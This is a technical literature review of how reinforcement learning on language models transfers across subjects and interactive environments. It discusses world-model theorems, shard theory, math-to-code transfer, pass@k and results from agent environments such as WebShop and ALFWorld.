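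These models learned to predict and had no goals to pursue, so reinforcement learning may behave differently. *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning* (2026) trained agents on one collection of tasks and then on a sequence of new collections. A little variety in the first collection improved learning on the later ones, but a lot hindered it. This result again concerns how well agents learn tasks, but it suggests that more variety does not always make a learner more adaptable.

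### What competence at many goals requires

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that if an agent succeeds at a wide range of goals, however it was trained, its choices must contain a world model. By this they mean an approximation of the probability that each action in each state leads to each next state.

The theorem covers environments with a finite number of states and at least two actions, in which the probabilities never change and every state is reachable from every other. That last condition excludes irreversible steps, such as buying a non-refundable ticket. The agent sees the full state and always makes the same choice in the same circumstances. Its goals are sequences of up to $n$ sub-goals, or choices between such sequences, and $n$ is called the depth. For every such goal, its chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times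 the best achievable chance. If $p$ is the true probability of some transition and $\hat p$ is the estimate recovered from the agent's choices, then

$$|\hat p-p|\le\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

Suppose an action works half the time and an agent achieves at least 90 per cent of the best possible success rate. The error in the recovered probability is then at most 0.24 for goals of depth 11 and at most 0.075 for goals of depth 101. If the agent achieves only half the best possible success rate, the error at depth 101 is still at most 0.1. An agent's behaviour on long sequences is therefore very informative even if it often fails at them.

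The proof relies on giving the agent goals that it can meet in two ways. Suppose a button opens a door 70 per cent of the time. The agent can either turn left and then have the door open at most $k$ times in 100 presses, or turn right and then have it open more than $k$ times. When $k$ is 40, a competent agent turns right, and when $k$ is 90 it turns left. It switches at a value close to 70, so anyone who tests enough values of $k$ can estimate the button's reliability from the agent's first moves. The proof only requires the agent to be competent at a small set of goals like these.

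Richens and colleagues tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, but the average error of the recovered model still fell as the agents became able to handle longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random or see only part of the state. For agents that randomize, the proof requires $\delta$ to be below one half and gives a somewhat looser bound. Cifuentes also showed that the theorem holds for agents that are competent at only a narrower class of goals.

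Agents need a world model to pursue goals that take several steps, but not if they care only about the next step. Richens and colleagues proved that such a short-sighted agent can choose optimally even when its choices give no information about the transition probabilities.

This supports one part of the storage argument, since anything that pursues many long goals must contain information about how its surroundings respond. But the theorem covers different goals within a single environment. An agent that can achieve every goal in a simulated shop need not know anything about a code repository. Richens and colleagues point out that adapting to new environments requires further knowledge about causes. In the illustrative figures, 100 bits might therefore be enough to specify a new goal in a familiar environment, but in a new environment the agent would also have to learn how that environment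 works, either in training or on the spot.

The theorem also does not show that the agent plans. Richens and colleagues state that it proves the agent's policy contains a model, not that the agent uses the model for any particular purpose. A large set of habits could satisfy the theorem if it produced the right choices. Because the theorem assumes the agent is already competent, it leaves open whether varied training is needed to make it so.

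### A procedure that pre-training may already supply

Hubinger and colleagues' argument is about training from scratch, but reinforcement learning on a language model starts from a system already trained on a vast number of plans, proofs, repair manuals and accounts of people overcoming obstacles. Predicting such text well may require something like a general procedure for working towards a goal. Hubinger and colleagues also suggest that a model that learns to predict people, who often search for ways to get what they want, could reuse the same machinery for its own search.

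If so, pre-training has already supplied the 50,000 bits. The comparison for $n$ tasks becomes $100n$ bits against $1{,}000n$, so the general procedure needs fewer bits from the first task. Reinforcement learning would only have to activate it, and training on mathematics problems alone might be enough. If activating it took 5,000 bits, the break-even point would be 6 tasks instead of 56.

The training loop gives this objection some support. A model learns nothing from a task it always fails, so training begins by strengthening things the model already does at least occasionally. In their block-building tests, Everitt and colleagues also found models that could measure carefully but often didn't when measuring was part of a larger task. Training could close a gap like that without teaching any new ability.

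But pre-training also reduces the number of additional bits needed for narrow routines. A model that has read millions of bug fixes might need only 80 more bits for a good debugging routine, fewer than the 100 needed to specify a goal to the general procedure. Nobody knows the real numbers, so the revised example shows only that the break-even point could be very low.

Training only on code repair could produce a model that works persistently towards any stated objective, or one that does so only when it sees a repository and a set of tests. Both would earn the same reward in training. The unrestricted version may have the shorter description, which would favour it, but every update comes from an attempt to repair code, so nothing directly trains the model to behave the same way on an airline's website. On this account, varied tasks would still matter because they widen the range of situations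 that trigger an existing procedure. That might take far fewer environments than building the procedure from nothing.

The small gains that Xi and colleagues found outside WebShop, a simulated shop, don't establish whether training there activated a general goal-pursuing procedure. The training may have activated one only weakly, or a 7-billion-parameter model may not have had much of one to activate. The scores could also have risen because the model got better at issuing commands in the required format.

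### Habits triggered by context

Alex Turner and Quintin Pope gave a different account of what training produces in their 2022 work on shard theory. They argue that when a computation leads to reward, the reward strengthens it for use in similar situations. The result is a collection of "shards", each of which influences decisions in the situations that activate it. An agent may then appear to pursue a single goal in training even though no part of it represents that goal or searches for ways to achieve it.

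A coding agent might learn to reread an error message and try again. On an airline's website, the same habit could lead it to retry a payment that failed with an error. But it might do nothing when a search for flights returns an empty list, because that doesn't look like an error. An agent with a general procedure would recognize both as obstacles to booking the user's trip. A test of persistence that used only error messages could not distinguish between these agents.

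This view also challenges the storage argument's assumption that the alternative to one general procedure is a set of complete, separate routines. Habits can be small and can combine. If rereading messages, checking results and trying alternatives each help in dozens of tasks, a new task may require few additional bits. The break-even point would then be much higher than 56, or might not exist.

One reply is that fixed habits work only in familiar situations. To win a game with rules it has never seen, an agent needs to explore, work out how the game responds, and form new habits as it plays. If training keeps presenting unfamiliar games, it rewards procedures that do this well. As in the argument about dividing training effort, training cannot prepare a separate habit for every game in advance, so varied environments would favour a general procedure for forming habits over any particular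 set of habits.

Defenders of the habits view can accept such a generator and still deny that it serves one goal. Habits could trigger it at different moments for different purposes, such as finding out what the available actions do, getting past a locked door, or recovering from a mistake. An agent with a fixed goal of winning has no advantage in a new game either, because it must first discover what counts as winning. The two sides then disagree about what directs the generator. Those who expect a single goal argue that training strengthens the generator only when its use leads to reward, and so ties its use more and more closely to whatever earns reward. This argument leaves open which goal that would be.

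Both kinds of structure may exist in the same model. Wurgaft and colleagues could predict the behavior of their small networks only by taking a weighted average of a memorizing method and a general one, and the weighting shifted during training. Grid tests by Arghal and colleagues suggest a similar mixture in a language model. The model nearly always reached the goal but sometimes fetched a useless key on the way, which could happen if a key in the grid triggered a habit.

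## What training on mathematics and competitive code transfers

If pre-training already gives a model a general way of working towards goals, reinforcement learning on mathematics alone might be enough to bring it out. Mathematics and competition programming are good test cases because several groups have trained models on one of them and tested those models on other subjects.

In mathematics and competitive programming, the model gets one self-contained problem and returns one answer. A mathematics answer only has to match the correct one. For contest code, the grader usually rewards a program only if it passes every test. The tests run after the attempt ends, so the model can't use a failed test to repair its program. It can correct its reasoning as it writes, but it never has to deal with obstacles in an outside environment, such as a flight search that returns no results or an official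 procedure that is blocked.

Researchers have mostly tested for transfer with benchmarks that, like the training tasks, consist of separate questions a program can mark. These benchmarks measure only ability, so a higher score in law or medicine is not evidence that the model pursues goals better in those fields.

### Which subjects gain

In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) compared reinforcement learning on six subjects: mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles, questions about tables, and "simulation" (predicting what code will do without running it). For each subject, they trained a separate copy of Qwen2.5-7B, a base model (one that has only been pre-trained), on 3,000 problems, then tested every copy on all six subjects. Mathematics, code and science benefited from training on other subjects, but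 logic, simulation and table questions improved little unless the model had trained on them. The 32-billion-parameter version showed a very similar pattern.

Cheng and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from pre-training, which covers mathematics, code and science heavily and the other three subjects lightly. They didn't measure that coverage, and difficulty could explain part of the difference instead. Within mathematics and code, most of the transfer appeared on the easier benchmarks, and much less appeared on AIME, a demanding American school competition, and on recent programming contests. The other three subjects included some of the tasks on which the base model scored lowest, so the effects of coverage and difficulty are hard to separate.

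The difficulty of the training problems also affected transfer. When Cheng and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model on mainly hard mathematics problems rather than a mixture of difficulties, its AIME score rose from 15.8 to 21.7 per cent. Its score on HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python functions, fell from 82.3 to 73.1 per cent.

*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) separates structured subjects, such as mathematics and code, from less structured ones, such as law, finance and medicine. It first compares 18 public models with their versions before reinforcement learning. Across 16 benchmarks, accuracy rose by an average of 2.87 percentage points in subjects that a model had trained on and fell by 3.19 points in the rest. Results varied widely between models. One 7-billion-parameter coding model gained 30 points in code and lost 23 elsewhere, while the 14-billion-parameter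 version gained about 25 points in code and 24 elsewhere.

Those models differ in their data and training methods, so Hu and colleagues also ran their own experiment. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 40,000 problems from one area at a time. Training on mathematics raised its mathematics accuracy by 3.13 points and lowered its accuracy elsewhere by 1.81. Its code scores improved, so the losses came from questions that require knowledge of fields like law and medicine. Training on code also lowered its accuracy on these knowledge questions. Training on knowledge questions improved its accuracy in mathematics but, oddly, not on other knowledge questions.

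This starting model had already learned to reason at length by imitating DeepSeek's R1. If learning to reason step by step brings a general benefit, the model may have had most of it before the experiment began. When Hu and colleagues repeated the mathematics run with Meta's Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, accuracy rose by 6.47 points in mathematics and by 1.41 points elsewhere, and both gains were statistically significant. Mathematics training therefore doesn't always make a model worse at other subjects, although both models improved about five points more in mathematics than elsewhere.

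### Does mathematics help or hurt code?

Li, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Can One Domain Help Others?*, trained Qwen2.5-7B and its instruction-tuned version on mathematics, code and logic puzzles. They concluded that training on mathematics improves performance on puzzles but often reduces it on code. After training on a general set of mathematics problems, the base model's average score rose from 9.1 to 24.1 per cent on two puzzle benchmarks and fell from 67.5 to 60.6 per cent on two code benchmarks. After training on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, its code average was only 29.6 per cent.

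Two other groups, by contrast, saw code scores rise after training on mathematics alone. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-14B-Base in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, and Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base in *Where and What to Reward?*. The table shows how scores on individual code benchmarks changed after reinforcement learning on general mathematics problems.

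| Study | Starting model | Code benchmark | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | HumanEval | 70.1 | 82.0 |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | MBPP | 64.8 | 39.2 |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | HumanEval | 82.9 | 78.1 |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | MBPP | 62.8 | 53.6 |
| Huan and colleagues | Qwen3-14B-Base | LiveCodeBench | 29.7 | 40.6 |
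| Yin and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Base | HumanEval | 58.5 | 82.9 |
| Yin and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Base | MBPP | 44.1 | 61.1 |

In the first two rows, the same model improved by 12 points on one benchmark and fell by 26 on the other. Both benchmarks test the writing of short Python functions, so a change in programming ability is unlikely to explain both results. Li and colleagues gave the model three worked examples before each MBPP question and none before HumanEval questions. The mathematics training may have affected how the model handled prompts with worked examples more than its ability to program.

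The wording around a question can greatly change a model's score. Li and colleagues trained the instruction-tuned model on knights-and-knaves puzzles, in which some characters always lie and others always tell the truth. They then tested it on MATH-500, a standard mathematics benchmark, and varied the prompt template, the fixed text that surrounds each question. The model scored 73.2 per cent with the template used in training, 1.8 per cent with Qwen's usual template, and 3.2 per cent with no template.

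The puzzle gains have a similar problem. Much of the increase came from zebra puzzles, in which the solver works out who owns what from a list of clues. The base model scored 0.27 per cent on these, which rose to 21.5 per cent after training on mathematics and 31.2 per cent after training on code. The copy trained on knights and knaves scored 30.7 or 0.56 per cent on the same puzzles, depending on the template. A score near zero may therefore mean that the model didn't write its answer in the form the grader expected. The score on knights and knaves rose from 17.9 to 26.7 per cent after mathematics training, which is better evidence of transfer.

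Formatting may also have distorted some of Hu and colleagues' comparisons. A finance model's accuracy on PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions with the answers yes, no or maybe, fell from 3.26 to 1.28 per cent after reinforcement learning. Guessing would get about 33 per cent right, so neither score is good evidence about medical reasoning.

Yin and colleagues checked for this in mathematics by sorting the errors on MATH-500. Mathematics training cut reasoning errors from 26.6 to 19.6 per cent of answers, while correct reasoning in the wrong format fell from 1.8 to 0.6 per cent, so most of the gain did not come from formatting. They didn't report the same check for code, where the gains were much larger.

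Larger models might transfer more, but the evidence is thin. Hu and colleagues found that the advantage in the trained subject grew with model size within families of public models. Yin and colleagues' 2026 study used models of up to 8 billion parameters, and the largest models in the transfer experiments described here have 32 billion. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) trained a commercial developer's model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7 Code, but on tasks set in working environments rather than contest problems.

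### Reinforcement learning compared with imitation

Huan and colleagues tested whether transfer depends on the training method as well as the subject. They trained three copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics problems. One copy was trained with reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for correct answers. The other two were trained with supervised fine-tuning to reproduce correct solutions written by a larger model, Qwen3-32B. It wrote the solutions for one copy with its long "thinking" mode on and those for the other with the mode off.

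The table gives average scores on three groups of four benchmarks, calculated from the individual scores. Three of these averages differ from the ones printed in the paper.

| Benchmarks | Base model | Reinforcement learning | Imitation, thinking on | Imitation, thinking off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 53.8 | 49.8 | 32.2 |
| Other reasoning | 30.2 | 51.0 | 45.3 | 44.1 |
| Non-reasoning | 45.7 | 53.2 | 21.1 | 29.0 |

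Imitation damaged skills unrelated to mathematics. On an instruction-following test, the copies trained by imitation fell from 69.2 to about 42 per cent, while the copy trained by reinforcement scored 70.0. Reinforcement learning probably avoided this damage because it trains the model on its own attempts, so each update changes its behaviour only slightly, whereas imitation trains it to write like another model. Huan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning shifted the model's next-token probabilities much less than imitation did.

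The average improvement in other reasoning is less impressive than it looks, because about two-thirds of it came from one planning benchmark, where the score rose from 10.7 to 65.4 per cent. Both imitation copies rose to nearly 70 per cent on the same benchmark, so the base model had probably been failing to give usable answers. The benchmark also consists of questions about plans and doesn't require the model to carry any out. On the other three benchmarks, reinforcement learning added 15.1 points in graduate-level science, 10.9 in contest code and 2.6 in healthcare exam questions.

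### Tool use learned from mathematics

A code interpreter gives a model a small environment to work in when it solves mathematics problems. The model can write a program, see what it prints and decide what to do next. In *Can Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning Generalize Across Diverse Domains?*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models to use a Python interpreter on mathematics problems alone, with up to ten rounds of tool use per problem. They then tested the models on other subjects.

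One test was a held-out part of WebInstruct, a collection of questions that includes physics, biology, business and philosophy as well as mathematics. The standard instruction-tuned 7-billion-parameter model scored 60.4 per cent without tools. Giving it the interpreter without training lowered this to 52.3 per cent. The model trained on mathematics scored 73.6 per cent. At 32 billion parameters, the corresponding scores were 68.5, 61.9 and 82.3 per cent. The benefit was smaller on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, where the smaller model scored 32.4 per cent without tools and 35.6 per cent after training.

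Chen and colleagues attribute part of the transfer to a standard interface. The model has to submit every final answer in a fixed format through an "answer" tool, which also ends the attempt. When they trained without this interface, the WebInstruct score fell by 8.7 points for the smaller model and 10.2 points for the larger one. The smaller model's drop is about two-thirds of its 13.2-point advantage over the standard model without tools.

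Removing the reward for correctly formatted tool calls also lowered the smaller model's score by 13.4 points, and removing the prompt template that separates thinking from tool calls lowered it by 12.2. Together with the loss from removing the interface, these add up to 34.3 points, far more than the whole gain. The components' effects must therefore overlap, and the interface cannot be credited with two-thirds of the transfer. Removing the interface also lowered the score on AIME 2025, a mathematics test, by 11.1 points, so the interface seems to have improved training in general, with no special effect on unfamiliar subjects. SimpleTIR, an earlier method that also trains tool use on mathematics, scored 70.7 per cent on WebInstruct without Chen and colleagues' framework.

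During training from the base model, the share of correctly formatted tool calls rose from 0.3 to 1.0, and the average number of rounds rose from 1.6 to 4. The model might have become more persistent, or it might only have learned to split its calculations into several programs. Chen and colleagues did not count how often the model tried again after an error.

### New skill or recovered skill

There are two main explanations for why training on mathematics improves a model's performance in other subjects. The training may teach the model to reason in ways it could not before. Or the model may have already learned to reason during pre-training but rarely done so when asked a question, in which case reinforcement learning only makes it use that skill more often.

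If training recovers an existing skill, the base model should be able to solve the same problems as the trained model given enough attempts. A small intervention should produce much of the gain without any training, and the subject of the training problems should matter little as long as pre-training covered the test subject. If training creates a new skill, the trained model should solve problems that the base model never solves, and it should improve on unfamiliar subjects only with practice in them.

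Researchers test the first prediction with pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem succeeds. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small Qwen model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The base model solved an average of 23.5 per cent of them in a single random attempt, and all 29 within 64 attempts.

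Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) give the strongest evidence that a small cue can be enough to make a base model reason, in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*. They fixed only the first two tokens of a base model's reply and let it write the rest. For Olmo-3-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, the first token was a full stop with two line breaks and the second was "Okay". This raised its MATH-500 score from 42 to 78 per cent, compared with 75 per cent for the version trained by reinforcement learning. A similar opening, "Alright,", raised Qwen3-14B's score from 72 to 87 per cent.

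Reinforcement learning also made these openings more common. In Wang and colleagues' own training runs, the probability that Olmo began with its two opening tokens rose from 0.14 to 0.65. After the opening, the trained and untrained models' predictions of the next token mostly matched.

Wang and colleagues traced the effect to the training data. "Okay" begins 83 per cent of the synthetic reasoning examples in Olmo's mid-training, a stage between pre-training on general text and reinforcement learning. They replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a 10-billion-token sample of that data and trained the model again. When "Chicken" was the opening word, this model scored 37.2 per cent on MATH-500, while a model trained on the unedited sample scored 2.4 per cent. The word is arbitrary, and the model reasons after it because worked reasoning followed it in the data. So "recovered" skill in a modern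 base model need not come from ordinary web text, since developers may have included thousands of worked solutions in its training.

Yin and colleagues' results fit the second and third predictions. They trained one copy of their model on 5,000 everyday chat prompts, with rewards from a model of human preferences that had no access to correct answers. This copy scored 79.2 per cent on MATH-500, against 79.8 per cent for the copy trained on mathematics, and improved almost as much as that copy on HumanEval. Training on only 1,000 prompts produced most of the improvement on these benchmarks. The copy trained on mathematics scored slightly higher on AIME, with 14.3 per cent against 11.7.

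On harder problems, the opening words explain less of the gain from reinforcement learning. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) used 120 AIME problems, on which reinforcement learning had raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score from 10.0 to 19.3 per cent. Making the base model begin with "Alright" recovered 35 per cent of that gain. Letting the base model write the reply, but using the trained model's preferred next token at the roughly 4 per cent of positions where the two models differed, recovered 90.5 per cent. Inserting words such as "Wait" by fixed rules did not reproduce the benefit.

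In one of these problems, the base model counted two families of solutions without noticing that they overlapped. With the borrowed tokens, it checked for an overlap and got the right answer, though it still wrote most of the check itself. So the base model could carry out many of the necessary steps but often failed to start them. The trained model had learned when to start them, and neither explanation describes that very well. Everitt and colleagues found a similar shortfall in their block-building tests. Wang and colleagues used a larger Qwen model and longer replies, and found that an opening alone could match reinforcement learning on AIME 2024. The share left unexplained may therefore depend on the model and the length limit.

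Cheng and colleagues report some of the better evidence for new skills. They trained models on all six subjects and compared them with their base models at many values of $k$. On AIME, the 7-billion-parameter base model caught up with the trained one at 64 attempts, as expected if training recovers existing skills, but the trained 32-billion-parameter model kept its advantage at every value of $k$ tested. On zebra puzzles, which are probably rarer in pre-training text, the trained models solved problems that the base models did not solve at any number of attempts tested. The models had trained on zebra puzzles, so this result is evidence of direct learning rather than transfer from mathematics.

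*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identified 13 internal features that had no measurable link to reasoning in the first few training checkpoints but a clear one by the end. Training may have created new features, or the model may have begun to use existing ones in a new place.

Pass@k can overstate or understate a base model's ability. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing has about a 23 per cent chance of hitting the right one at least once in 256 attempts. A base model can therefore get credit for problems it cannot solve. It can also fail every attempt at a problem that is only slightly beyond it. If a problem takes 20 steps and the base model gets each step right 60 per cent of the time, it will solve the whole problem about once in 27,000 attempts. If training raised its success on each step to 90 per cent,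 it would succeed in 12 per cent of attempts. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) counts this kind of change as a new capability, because the complete solution was effectively absent before. Someone who looked only at the individual steps would call it an improvement in existing skills.

*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reviews the dispute, describes it as unresolved, and suggests that the answer depends on how close a task is to what the base model can already do. Most of these results fit that suggestion. Gains that carry over from mathematics to code or science look largely like recovery of abilities the base model already had, because openings and unrelated prompts can produce them too. Gains in unfamiliar subjects seem to require practice in those subjects, and mathematics provides little of it.

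Recovery from a failed search would make it more plausible that narrow training can also bring out a general tendency to pursue goals, but the skill may appear only in certain circumstances. When Wang and colleagues inserted "Okay" at the start of the first or second paragraph of a reply, Olmo solved about 70 per cent of the MATH-500 problems. When they inserted it at the third paragraph or later, Olmo solved 23 to 30 per cent, fewer than without the cue. An agent on an airline's website may be many steps into its task when the first search fails, so a habit that training tied to the start of a mathematics answer might not appear.

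## What training in one interactive environment transfers

An agent in a simulated shop or kitchen faces obstacles in its environment that mathematics problems lack, so training there might teach a general way of working towards goals even if training on mathematics doesn't. Researchers have mostly tested for this by measuring success rates in other environments, which again measures ability rather than goal pursuit.

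### Five environments, one at a time

Xi and colleagues trained copies of Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, each in one of five environments, and tested every copy in all five. The environments were WebShop; SearchQA, where the agent answers questions using a search engine; TextCraft, where it crafts items from the game Minecraft; ALFWorld, where it does household chores; and BabyAI, where it moves through a grid of rooms and handles objects.

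The 3-billion-parameter copies gained an average of 50.7 points in the environment they had trained in and 3.3 points in the others. The 7-billion-parameter copies gained an average of 41.5 and 3.4 points, respectively. The table gives the larger model's scores, averaged over eight attempts per task.

| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of them | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
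| WebShop | 86.5 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | 46.1 | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | 80.9 | 31.5 | 78.0 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | 92.0 | 72.9 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | 88.8 |

Much of the small average gain came from BabyAI, where scores rose by about 10.6 points after training in a different environment. Across the other four environments, the gain was only about 1.7 points. Scores in SearchQA barely changed on average, and scores in ALFWorld fell slightly.

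The largest transfer was from SearchQA to WebShop, where the score rose by 18.5 points. In one case that Xi and colleagues examined, the original model pasted the whole shopping request into the search box and then chose an item from the wrong category. The model trained in SearchQA searched for the key details and found the right product. Writing good queries is useful in both environments, but training in WebShop raised the SearchQA score by only 2.1 points, so having search in both doesn't guarantee transfer. Training in TextCraft, which has no search command, also raised the WebShop score by 9.7 points. Some of the improvement in WebShop may therefore come from a more basic skill, such as handling many turns of interaction.

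The worst transfer was from BabyAI to WebShop, where training on BabyAI lowered the score from 28.6 to 10.3. Xi and colleagues attribute the drop to BabyAI's interface, which lists the valid actions at each step. They argue that the model came to depend on the list and could not choose valid actions without it.

This explanation fits only some of the results. After training in BabyAI, the 3-billion-parameter model improved in WebShop, from 15.3 to 28.4. The larger model's scores rose slightly in TextCraft and ALFWorld, although neither supplies such a list in this study. Xi and colleagues don't report how much results vary between training runs, so the larger model's collapse in WebShop could partly reflect one unlucky run.

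How an environment responds to mistakes may matter too. ALFWorld returns "Nothing happens" for every invalid command, which gives the agent no hint about what to change. Xi and colleagues think this is one reason skills from other environments transfer poorly to it.

An ALFWorld-trained agent also struggled to use feedback in SearchQA. In one example, it repeated nearly the same search, returned the same answer and eventually failed. The agent trained in SearchQA also failed at first, but it made its queries more specific until it found the answer. Both agents kept trying, so counting retries would be a poor test of useful persistence, although one pair of transcripts can't establish how common this difference is.

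### Training in a second environment

Xi and colleagues next trained each 7-billion-parameter copy in a second environment, which gave 20 ordered pairs of environments. The copies retained most of what they had learned in the first environment, where their scores fell by an average of 2.0 points. The largest drop was 9.3 points, in TextCraft after further training in SearchQA.

Experience in one environment did not generally make the model better at the next one by the end of training. In 15 of the 20 pairs, the copy with earlier training had a lower final score in the second environment than the copy trained only there. The average difference over all 20 pairs was 2.3 points. Despite reporting these scores, the paper concludes that copies with earlier training generally match or exceed copies trained only in the second environment.

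Each pair also left three environments that the model had never trained in. Across those 60 scores, the average gain over the original model was 3.8 points, compared with 3.4 points after training in one environment. The second environment added only 0.4 points on average, even though it came with extra training.

Training in two environments in sequence could also have a very different effect from training in either one alone. Training in ALFWorld alone raised the BabyAI score from 67.0 to 72.9, and training in WebShop alone raised it to 79.2, but training in ALFWorld and then WebShop lowered it to 49.7. The order also mattered, since a copy of the model trained in BabyAI and then SearchQA scored 15.6 points higher in TextCraft than one trained in the reverse order. Xi and colleagues suggest that BabyAI's more detailed feedback makes it a better starting point.

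The study also trained the model in all five environments, either one after another or in a random mixture. Both methods led to similar final scores, so one model could learn all five. But this left no unfamiliar environment in which to test whether the mixture helps. The only evidence on that question comes from the results for pairs of environments, and two environments used in sequence may work differently from a mixture of five.

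### Which environments do least damage elsewhere

In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues at Meta looked for properties of an environment that predict how well training in it transfers. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in one of four environments and tested it in the other three. The environments were WebShop, ALFWorld, SciWorld (a simulated science laboratory) and Sokoban (a puzzle in which the player pushes a box across a grid to a target).

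The original model almost never succeeded in WebShop or SciWorld, which would have hidden any decline there. The researchers therefore prepared two starting models. They trained one briefly with reinforcement learning in WebShop. They trained the other further by imitation, mostly on expert runs in SciWorld, with some of the first model's runs in ALFWorld and WebShop.

The second starting model got worse in every environment it wasn't trained on, so "better transfer" in this study mostly means a smaller drop in performance. The table shows that model's changes in percentage points, averaged over three training runs, and the two properties that Liu and colleagues think matter.

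| Trained in | Characters per observation | Average steps | Change in the same environment | Average change in the other three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | +20.2 | −2.2 |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | +35.7 | −3.7 |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | +28.7 | −4.7 |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | +60.6 | −6.7 |

The paper reports two WebShop scores for the copy trained in ALFWorld, 30.5 and 17.8 per cent. The table uses the higher score. Using the lower one would make ALFWorld's average loss larger.

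Liu and colleagues call the first property state information richness, meaning how much information the agent has to process at each step. They estimate it by counting the characters in an observation. The second is planning complexity, or how hard it is to plan a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. They estimate this by the average number of steps per attempt, counting every failed attempt as 50 steps.

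The average step count depends on both how long the solutions are and how often the model finds one. If a model solved a puzzle in seven moves one time in seven and failed otherwise, the puzzle's average would be about 44 steps, the same as Sokoban's, even though its solutions are short.

Sokoban scores high on both measures. Each observation lists the coordinates of the walls, the box, the player and the target, and the agent has to plan ahead because it can push the box but cannot pull it out of a corner. ALFWorld is a more realistic simulation, and its household chores resemble the laboratory tasks in SciWorld, but its observations are about half as long. The model succeeded in 18.0 per cent of SciWorld tasks before training, 13.0 per cent after training in Sokoban and 10.0 per cent after training in ALFWorld. Liu and colleagues conclude that picking out relevant information and planning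 ahead transfer better than familiarity with a realistic setting.

The copies trained in Sokoban had also learned less in their own environment, which might explain why they lost less elsewhere. To check this, the researchers doubled the Sokoban training, which raised the gain there to 68.4 points. The average loss elsewhere grew to 4.7 points, still smaller than the 6.7 points lost after ALFWorld training. In SciWorld, however, the success rate fell to 9.7 per cent, slightly below that of the ALFWorld copy. Sokoban training's apparent advantage in SciWorld therefore disappeared once the model had learned Sokoban about as thoroughly as the other copy had learned ALFWorld.

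Correlations across only four environments are weak evidence, since even a perfect match in rank order would occur by chance one time in 24. The average losses in the table have a rank correlation of 0.4 with observation length and 0.6 with the number of steps, where 1 is a perfect match. The losses correlate more strongly with the gain in the training environment, at 0.8. Liu and colleagues describe this part of their evidence as indicative, not conclusive.

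They then tested information richness directly by adding irrelevant detail to the observations. They added objects such as a cracked bowl to the kitchen in ALFWorld, advertisements to WebShop's pages, and rubble to Sokoban's descriptions in places the player could not reach. The goals, actions and rewards stayed the same, and about half of the training attempts had the additions.

Adding irrelevant detail during training raised 11 of the 15 scores in environments outside the training, lowered three and left one unchanged. The average improvement was 2.8 points. The second starting model's largest improvement was in ALFWorld after training in WebShop, with a success rate of 17.0 per cent without the added detail and 25.8 per cent with it. The larger figure also exceeded the model's 21.9 per cent before any WebShop training. The other 14 scores remained below their starting levels, so irrelevant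 detail mostly reduced the damage from narrow training.

This is better evidence than the correlation because only one thing changed and the task stayed fixed. But it mainly shows that learning to ignore distractions helps, and long observations full of useful information may have a different effect. Longer observations should also have helped most in ALFWorld, which has the shortest ones. But for the second starting model, the additions helped more when it trained in WebShop, where observations were already long.

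Reasoning before each action also tended to protect performance in other environments. When Liu and colleagues turned reasoning off, the second starting model trained in ALFWorld succeeded in 1.0 per cent of WebShop tasks, compared with 30.5 per cent with reasoning. In ALFWorld, the first starting model did slightly better without reasoning, at 77.0 per cent against 73.0. A model that acts immediately can do well in a familiar environment but fail when the commands and pages change.

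Xi and colleagues found small average gains, unlike the losses in Liu and colleagues' study. Training in ALFWorld raised the WebShop score of Xi and colleagues' larger model by 5.7 points, but it lowered the scores of Liu and colleagues' two starting models by 19.2 and 7.8 points. Liu and colleagues' models had already trained in WebShop, so they had recent skills to lose. The studies also used different base models and prompts. Liu and colleagues' prompts listed the allowed actions in all four environments, so a missing list of valid actions cannot explain their losses.

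### One detailed office simulation

The results from Corecraft, Surge AI's simulated support desk for a seller of computer parts, are more encouraging. Mehta and colleagues trained GLM-4.6, a model with 357 billion parameters, on 1,000 Corecraft tasks, with 16 attempts at each. After one run through the tasks, its pass rate on 150 held-out Corecraft tasks rose from 25.4 to 36.8 per cent.

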